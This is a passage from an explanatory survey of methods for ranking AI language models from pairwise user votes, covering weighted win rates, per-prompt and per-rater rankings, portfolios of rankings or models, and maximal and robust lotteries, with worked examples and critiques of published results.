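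Their theory assumes that users choose among several models for each task but don't always pick the best one. The chance of picking a model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the value of its answer as the score. *Consumer welfare* is the average value of the answers users get for each task, summed over all tasks.

Suppose there are two tasks and one existing model, whose answers are worth 5 points on each, so consumer welfare is 10. A company can build a new model with 12 points of value to divide between the tasks.

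| Points on each task | Average win rate | Weighted win rate, both tasks | Consumer welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 12.0 | 17.0 |

A company that wants the highest win rate will build the all-rounder, which is slightly better than the existing model at every task. A larger lead adds little, because going from 6 to 12 on one task raises the win rate on that task only from 73% to almost 100%. The weighted win rate also counts the size of the improvement, so it favours the specialist, which adds far more to consumer welfare.

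Donahue and Raghavan prove that a new model with enough total value has the highest ordinary win rate when its win rate is equal on every task. Its weighted win rate is highest when all its value goes into the task where users are most likely to pick it, which is the one where existing models are weakest. Whenever maximising the ordinary win rate leads to equal win rates across tasks, switching to the weighted version strictly increases consumer welfare.

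A weak newcomer may specialise under either measure. With 8 points instead of 12, it wins 27% of the time on average if the points are divided equally among the tasks, and 48% if they all go into one task.

Users occasionally choose the specialist's worthless answers on the other task by mistake. They would be better off if the specialist refused to answer, but its weighted win rate on that task is zero either way. Improving a weak model can also make users worse off. In another of the paper's examples, one model's answer is worth 5 and its rival's improves from 1 to 4. Users then pick the rival 27% of the time instead of 2%, and the average value they get falls from about 4.9 to 4.7.

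Because of this, the weighted win rate can also lead two companies that are improving existing models to work on different tasks when users would gain more if they worked on the same one. Donahue and Raghavan prove that this happens only if one model is so far behind on both tasks that any improvement to it would reduce consumer welfare.

One test of the idea used MT-Bench-101, a set of 13 tasks on which answers score up to 10 points. A new model, with 120 points to divide among the tasks, joined a market of the three weakest models. Maximising its win rate gave it scores between 6 and 10 on every task. Maximising its weighted win rate gave it 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the other, which raised consumer welfare more. In a comparison of which tasks pairs of existing models would improve, the weighted win rate never led to a worse outcome than the ordinary one.

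All this depends on knowing how valuable an answer is. Donahue and Raghavan suggest asking users to rate the winning answer, perhaps with one to five stars, but they acknowledge that leaderboards use pairwise votes partly because people often score inaccurately. People also use scales differently, so a rater who gives everything five stars would have more influence than one who rarely gives more than three.

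The theory lets the value of an answer vary between tasks but not between users. The same arithmetic would apply if the two tasks were instead equally large groups of raters with different tastes. The win rate would then favour a model that both groups find slightly better than the old one, and the weighted win rate would favour a model that one group loves. But this assumes that one group's points are worth as much as the other's.

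### Whether leaderboards make models more alike

Raman, Fang and Chen found little sign that models have all become alike in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026). They followed 422 models on Arena from March 2024 to September 2026, using eight categories such as coding, maths and creative writing. They took each company's best model, adjusted its category results for its general strength and each category's average difficulty, and compared what was left. The companies' remaining strengths were about as similar as if they had been assigned at random.

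Of 104 combinations of company and category, 29 stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. For example, Cohere was consistently better at creative writing than its overall strength suggested, and Anthropic was consistently weaker in the English category.

Companies improved most in the categories where they were behind. For each additional ten points a company trailed the best rival in a category, its next model gained about five more points there. Companies first became more specialised and then less so. The gap between the leading model and the tenth fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. So the models have become closer in overall performance while keeping some of their own strengths.

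The two papers differ partly because they make different assumptions about companies. Donahue and Raghavan's new model can move points freely from one task to another. Raman and colleagues allow some companies to be better than others at improving particular skills. In one of their examples, each of two companies gets four times as much as its rival from investing in its own speciality. Each then invests only in that speciality, although both are trying to maximise their ordinary win rate.

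Raman and colleagues caution that their data can't show whether leaderboards caused any of these changes. The data also can't show how different the models would be under a weighted win rate. But the data do suggest that an ordinary leaderboard doesn't inevitably make all models the same.

### Endogenous weights in economics

Economists often study consumers who want different things, and several have proposed endogenous weights. The proposal closest to a leaderboard is in *Sorting Big Data by Revealed Preference with Application to College Ranking* (Hu, 2020). Published college rankings give fixed weights to criteria such as graduation rates and class sizes. Hu objects that students care about many other things, including tuition and distance from home, and that each student weighs them differently. Hu therefore ranks colleges using only the choices of students admitted to more than one.

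The calculation starts from a table P, in which P(i, j) is the share of students admitted to college i who attend college j. P(i, i) is the share who attend i itself, which was 39% for UCLA in 2018. These enrolment rates come from official statistics, and Hu estimates the other entries from an online survey of where students went.

Each row of P can be read as one college's ranking of all the colleges, based on where its admitted students go. The method averages these rankings and gives more weight to those from colleges with high scores. If π(i) is the score of college i, the scores must satisfy

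π(i) = π(1) × P(1, i) + π(2) × P(2, i) + … + π(n) × P(n, i)

The scores are therefore an eigenvector of the table.

Hu tried this on twelve American universities. Harvard came first with a score of 0.277, followed by Stanford with 0.204 and MIT with 0.136, while the University of North Carolina came last with 0.008. Among students admitted to both Harvard and Stanford who chose one of them, 56% chose Harvard, or odds of 1.27 to 1. The ratio of their scores is higher, at 1.36, because Harvard also does better than Stanford against the other universities.

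A college can raise its score by persuading more of its admitted students to enrol. In Hu's calculation, raising Caltech's enrolment rate from 40% to 70% increases its score by 28%, but Caltech stays in sixth place. Hu also warns that the survey may include too many science and engineering students, and that existing rankings may have influenced students' choices.

The method allows for differences between students in that each can choose a college for any reason. But it weights colleges, not students. If votes between AI models replace the enrolment data, with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the formula gives the Rank Centrality scores described earlier, which don't protect a minority of raters.

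Other economic methods use weights for different purposes. Demange's handicap method weights the raters themselves but favours those who agree with the ranking. Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, estimates how reliable people's information is on an issue and sets limited voting weights accordingly. Like reliability weights, this method suits questions of fact better than questions of taste.

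*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) estimates individual consumers' preferences from pairwise choices. It reweights the choices because some comparisons are more likely to be observed than others, much as Arena corrects for uneven matching. Like Caoui's model of demand for AI models, this method can show how much tastes differ. A publisher could use such estimates to find raters whom a list serves badly, but would still need a rule like local stability to decide when those raters should get a place on the list.

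## Publishing several rankings, a shortlist or a lottery

If a publisher finds that a single ranking hides too much disagreement, it can rank the models separately for each prompt or each rater, choose a few rankings or models that complement one another, or give each model a probability instead of a rank.

### A ranking for each prompt

A site could rank models on SQL database queries by fitting Bradley-Terry to the SQL votes alone. But SQL queries are only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, and a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would need around a million votes in total. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, avoid splitting the votes by training a language model that reads a prompt and outputs a Bradley-Terry score for every ranked model. Votes on similar prompts can then improve the scores for SQL.

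Frick and colleagues start with an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score for each ranked model. They then train it to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, except that the scores can change with the prompt. They used up to 1.5 million Arena votes on 130 models. Adding a model to the list requires new votes and further training.

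One version also learns from "both bad" votes. It adds an imaginary bad model with a fixed score of zero, and two real models with low scores are more likely to get a "both bad" vote. The scores then give some indication of how good an answer is, as well as which of two answers is better.

On 41,507 votes left out of training, the prompt-specific scores predicted the outcome better than a single ranking did, and the improvement was several times as large as the single ranking's improvement over guessing. This is good evidence that the order of the models depends on the prompt.

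In January 2025, Frick and colleagues also entered four routers on Chatbot Arena, each of which sent every prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. All four beat the best single model available to them. The top router scored 1,389 points to that model's 1,364, which implies it would win about 54% of votes between the two. Part of the 25-point lead is probably luck, because this router was the best of four and a larger version of it scored lower.

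A company can also combine the scores for many prompts into one leaderboard for its own staff. For Arena's maths and Chinese categories, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the ranking from real votes, and the trained model needs no votes on those prompts. The company still has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose model X leads model Y by 3 units of log-odds on code, which makes up 40% of prompts, and trails by 1.5 on everything else. Averaging the scores puts X ahead by 52 Elo points. Frick and colleagues instead fit a new Bradley-Terry ranking to the predicted votes, which would put Y narrowly first with 51% of those votes.

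Like any router that uses only the prompt, the method can pick up differences between people only where they show in the prompt, for instance in its language. If both camps in the 60–40 population ask the same questions, the trained model can predict only that a beats f in 60% of votes. A leaderboard built from one person's past prompts has the same limit, because it reflects what that person asks for, not which answers they like.

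### How certain a prompt's ranking is

Splitting a ranking by prompt also makes it easier to mistake noise for a real strength on one type of prompt. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) calculate an interval for each model's rank on a given type of prompt. They give each model a baseline score and add an adjustment for each of the prompt's tags, such as "code" or "creativity".

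They then estimate the gap in score between each pair of models, with a margin of error. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals clearly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly behind it. Arena's rank spread instead compares separate margins for each model's score, which can make the range of possible ranks too wide, a problem that estimating the gaps avoids.

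Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied this to ten models in Arena's July 2025 release. The table shows the estimated ranks of two of them, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Type of prompt | Grok-4 | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|
| "Code" tag only | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–4) |
| "Specificity" tag only | 1 (1) | 10 (6–10) |
| Complex coding, six tags | 10 (10) | 2 (1–3) |
| Creative task, four tags | 1 (1) | 9 (4–10) |

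The contrast between coding and creative tasks is far too large to be noise, but most other differences are much less certain. For eight of the ten single tags, at least four of the ten models could rank first.

Even the narrow intervals depend on the assumption that each tag adds a fixed amount. Real prompts usually have several tags, so a ranking for "specificity" alone describes a kind of prompt that people may rarely write. A table of ten models and ten tags also contains 100 intervals, about five of which will probably miss the true rank.

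The results for prompt length are a clearer warning. Among five older models, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first on prompts of fewer than 240 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Beyond 1,127 tokens, each of the five could have held any rank based on these votes, though the models may still differ in quality. Avelar Menendez and colleagues sensibly suggest choosing by cost or speed in such cases. They leave differences between users for future work.

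### A ranking for each rater

Ranking the models separately for each rater takes more votes per rater than almost anyone casts. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reduce the number needed by sharing information between raters. They assume that raters' tastes follow a few common patterns. The table of every rater's scores for every item is then roughly *low-rank*, meaning that each row is close to a mix of the same few basic rows.

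The wavering 60–40 population, in which raters vote for the model they prefer 90% of the time, shows why this helps. It has a single pattern, the order from a to f, which 60% of raters follow and 40% reverse. Once the analyst has learned this pattern from other people's votes, one vote for a over b implies a 93% chance that the rater is in the majority, so it also helps predict the rater's choice between e and f.

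The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's chance of preferring one item to another, for every pair, with a penalty that keeps the number of patterns small.
2. Convert these chances to log-odds, which are the gaps between the rater's scores.
3. Average the gaps to get one score per item for each rater.

A further correction removes the bias that the penalty causes, so the method can give intervals for each person's ranking. If there are about as many raters as pairs of items, the number of votes needed from each rater depends mainly on the number of patterns and hardly on the number of items. Meeting that condition on a board with 427 models would take about 91,000 raters. With fewer raters, each must vote more often.

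Fan and colleagues tested this on simulated votes about short videos and have not tried it on votes about AI models. They simulated the votes from data on how long 780 people watched 40 videos, treating viewing time as a measure of taste. Each simulated user compared about 390 pairs, far more than most people on Arena ever will. In the table, a range of true places means a tie.

| Video's true place for all users | Interval | True place for one user | Interval |
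|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–8 |
| 3 | 2–8 | 2–4 | 1–10 |
| 5 | 2–7 | 13–14 | 2–20 |
| 37 | 36–38 | 33 | 34–38 |
| 38 | 37–39 | 40 | 39–40 |

Even with 390 votes, the user's intervals are wide near the top, where a leaderboard reader most needs precision. They are good enough to tell which videos this person would dislike. One interval narrowly misses the true place, 33rd, although the method should get all 40 intervals right in 95% of such data sets. A single miss is only weak evidence of a problem, but it's a reason to test the method further.

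The method requires a record of who cast each vote, and it assumes that each rater's pairs are chosen at random. Arena's public data meet neither condition. Sharing information between raters also pulls each person's estimated ranking towards the common patterns, so a rater with very unusual taste will get a ranking that suits more typical people unless they vote a lot.

### Choosing a few rankings

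A publisher could also offer readers a few rankings and let each reader pick one. Moondra and colleagues call such a set a *portfolio* and judge it by *coverage*. A ranking covers a vote at error λ if it gave the winning model at least a 1 − λ chance of winning, which is 65% at λ = 0.35. A portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings does.

A *greedy algorithm* builds the portfolio of rankings. It starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes, until the portfolio covers a target share, such as 95% of votes.

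Suppose the candidate rankings for the wavering 60–40 population are the pooled ranking, one fitted to the majority's votes and one fitted to the minority's. The model earlier in the alphabet wins 58% of all votes.

| Candidate | Votes covered at λ = 0.35 | Added after the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ranking | 0% | 0% |
| Majority's ranking | 58% | chosen first |
| Minority's ranking | 42% | 42% |

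The pooled ranking covers no votes because it never gives a model more than a 63% chance of winning a comparison. The algorithm picks the majority's ranking first and the minority's second, and the two rankings together cover every vote.

On Arena's July 2025 release, the algorithm chose from the global ranking and the 388 group rankings described earlier. At λ = 0.35, five rankings covered over 96% of decisive votes, while the global ranking covered 21%. The five came from Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic code and Romanian domain-knowledge prompts. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

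Coverage can be high even when no such clusters exist. If the 60–40 population had no camps, and every rater had the same 58% chance of choosing the earlier model, the two opposite rankings would still cover every vote. One matches any vote for the earlier model, the other matches any vote for the later one, and the analyst chooses between them after seeing who won. For the same reason, the five random orders mentioned earlier would cover about 97% of coin tosses, since the chance that all five place the loser higher is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%.

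The candidates on Arena could easily have included such rankings, because the groups were very small and nothing was tested on unused votes. The results at stricter levels are also implausibly good. Even when the winner had to have at least a 95% chance of winning, seven rankings covered 95% of votes, and one of the seven came from prompts in Latin. Some Arena votes are close to arbitrary, such as those on prompts containing only "hello", so no accurate set of rankings could give the winner such a high chance in nearly all of them.

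A fair test would check the whole portfolio against unused votes and random groups of the same sizes, as in the earlier checks. After choosing the five rankings, the analyst would assign each unused vote to one of them by its language and task, without looking at the winner. The five rankings would have to predict those votes better than the global ranking does, and better than five rankings chosen in the same way from random groups.

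The difference would be easy to see in the log loss on new votes. If a pair of models splits 58–42 among identical raters, a ranking that gives the favourite a 90% chance has a log loss of 1.03, worse than the 0.69 from giving each model a 50% chance. If language did identify two camps whose members vote for their favourite 90% of the time, a ranking for each camp that gives its favourite a 90% chance would have a log loss of 0.33.

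With rater IDs, the analyst could instead use half of each person's votes to pick a ranking for them, then check how well that ranking predicts the other half. This would directly test whether people belong to clusters.

### Choosing a few models

A shortlist, or portfolio, of models is harder to evaluate because each vote compares only two models. Moondra and colleagues use their 389 rankings to estimate how the other models would have done. For each vote, they give more weight to rankings under which the actual winner was more likely to win. They then average over the weighted rankings to estimate each other model's chance of doing at least as well as the winner. A model covers the vote if that chance is at least 80%.

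The greedy shortlist begins with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview of Grok 3. These six reach a reported coverage of 61%, compared with 21% for the top six of the global ranking. The claim that six complementary models serve twice as many votes as the global top six comes from a second shortlist, built with integer programming, which reaches 39%.

These figures can't all use the same measure. DeepSeek-R1 alone has a coverage of 29.5% in the greedy list, but it is also one of the global top six, and six models can't cover fewer votes than one of them. The comparison therefore does not show that the complementary shortlist is better. The estimates also depend on the small-group rankings, which themselves need testing. Local stability has a clearer meaning for a shortlist, though it needs more votes from each person.

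### Maximal lotteries

Another option is to replace the order with probabilities. The method is based on a game in which two players each secretly choose a model, and a random vote between the two models decides who wins. A *maximal lottery* is an optimal mixed strategy for this game. It gives each model a probability, and a model drawn with these probabilities wins at least half the votes on average, whichever model the opponent chooses. Peter Fishburn proposed the method in 1984, after Germain Kreweras had described a version in 1965, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026).

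The calculation uses only the pooled table and doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to hold. It is most useful when majority preferences form a cycle, as they do here.

| Share of votes that the row's model won | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 70% | 40% |
| Y | 30% | – | 60% |
| Z | 60% | 40% | – |

The maximal lottery picks X and Y 25% of the time each and Z 50% of the time. Against X, it wins 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 50% of votes, counting half a win when the lottery itself picks X. It also wins half the votes against Y and against Z. With three models in a cycle, each model's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Z gets the highest probability because X's margin over Y is the largest, although X has the highest average share of votes and would come first under Bradley-Terry. The probabilities are therefore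 a poor guide to which model is best on its own.

If one model beats every other, the lottery always picks it. In the A, B, C population, A gets 100% of the probability, although Bradley-Terry puts B first. In the 60–40 population, model a beats every other model with 60% of the votes, so it also gets 100%, and the favorites of the 40% of raters who like it least get 0%. A 51% majority would have the same effect. A mixture that draws model a 60% of the time and model f 40% of the time, which might seem fairer, wins only 46% of votes against model a. Maximal lotteries resolve cycles, but they give a consistent minority no more influence than a majority vote would.

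Maximal lotteries have some advantages over a ranking. Adding an exact copy of a model only splits that model's probability between the two, whereas adding a copy of A dropped B from first place to third under Bradley-Terry. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that an inexact copy can still change the lottery, however similar it is. Maximal lotteries are also the rule that reaches the limit on average utility proved by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, while the Borda order can fall far short of it.

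A more serious weakness is that a small change in the mix of raters can change the result sharply. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* gives an example with three models and two groups of raters, English speakers and Spanish speakers. In both groups, 80% prefer model 1 to model 2, and 80% prefer model 2 to model 3. Among English speakers, 80% also prefer model 1 to model 3, but 80% of Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 gets all the probability. If they cast 49%, models 1 and 3 each get a probability of 49.5%.

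### Robust lotteries

The same paper proposes a *robust lottery* to reduce this dependence. The analyst divides the votes into groups and chooses a number ρ, the largest fraction of the total weight that might move from some groups to others. The robust lottery has the highest guaranteed win rate against any model, however the groups' shares change within that limit. At ρ = 0, it is the ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1, any single group could make up the whole population, so the robust lottery is the one with the highest guaranteed win rate in its worst group.

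The table shows the result for the 60–40 population, assuming the analyst treats each camp as a group and raters always vote for the model they prefer.

| ρ | Possible size of the majority camp | Probability of a | Probability of f | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40% to 80% | 75% | 25% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 0% to 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

At ρ = 1, the lottery includes the minority's favourite, but gives it half of the draws whether the minority is 40% or 1%. At smaller values of ρ, the minority has no effect unless the allowed changes could turn it into a majority, which here requires a ρ above 0.1.

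The paper divides Arena raters into four groups by the language of their prompts. The ordinary lottery picks only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery at ρ = 1 spreads its choices over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On the fifth of the votes held out for testing, the win rate rose in the worst group and fell slightly in the best groups as ρ increased. The gap between results on the fitted and held-out votes also fell, from about 6 percentage points to about 2. A similar test on HUMAINE, with raters grouped by ethnicity, showed the same pattern.

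These results are more convincing than the coverage figures for portfolios because they come from unused votes. But some of the gain may come from models that write better Polish or Chinese rather than from differences in taste. The robust lottery also doesn't protect a minority within a group. If the English-speaking raters formed two camps, the larger one would decide which model counted as good for English. The method also treats a pair of models with no votes in a group as a tie, which could matter a lot for small languages.

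The method can easily include practical limits, such as a maximum average cost per request. For most readers, the models it gives a positive probability are more useful as a shortlist than as a lottery. If a site used the probabilities to assign a random model to each request, everyone in the 60–40 population would get their least favourite model half the time at ρ = 1. If the site showed people both a and f and let them choose, everyone would get their favourite.

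### What each alternative costs

| Output | Data it needs | Choice the publisher must defend |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings by prompt | A very large set of votes with the text of the prompts | How to combine prompts |
| Rankings by rater | Linked votes from many people on random pairs | How many patterns of taste to allow |
| Portfolio | Votes with group labels, and unused votes for testing | Which groups to consider and what counts as covered |
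| Maximal lottery | The pooled table | Whether a narrow majority should decide everything |
| Robust lottery | Enough votes on each pair in every group | The groups and how much their sizes might change |

Publishing more rankings requires more votes for the same precision. If a site divides its votes into five equal groups and fits each one separately, a margin of error of 10 points becomes about 22. The site would have to collect five times as many votes to get back to 10. Sharing information between groups or prompts reduces the number of votes needed, but the results then depend more on assumptions about what those groups or prompts have in common. Linking votes to people also requires keeping records of who asked what, which some users won't want.

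Publishing several rankings also gives readers more work. Five rankings of 427 models contain 2,135 places, and each reader has to work out which ranking applies to them. A separate ranking for every prompt is useful to a router but not to a person. Companies can quote whichever ranking favors their model, and with 389 to choose from, almost any model will come near the top of one.

The choice of groups is the hardest to defend, because the result can depend heavily on which groups the publisher recognises. Suppose 1% of raters in the 60–40 population like c best and the publisher makes them a third group. At ρ = 1, the robust lottery then picks c a third of the time. If the publisher leaves these raters in one of the other groups, the lottery never picks c. A publisher that fixes its groups before it sees the results, and gives its reasons, at least can't choose them to favour a particular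 model.
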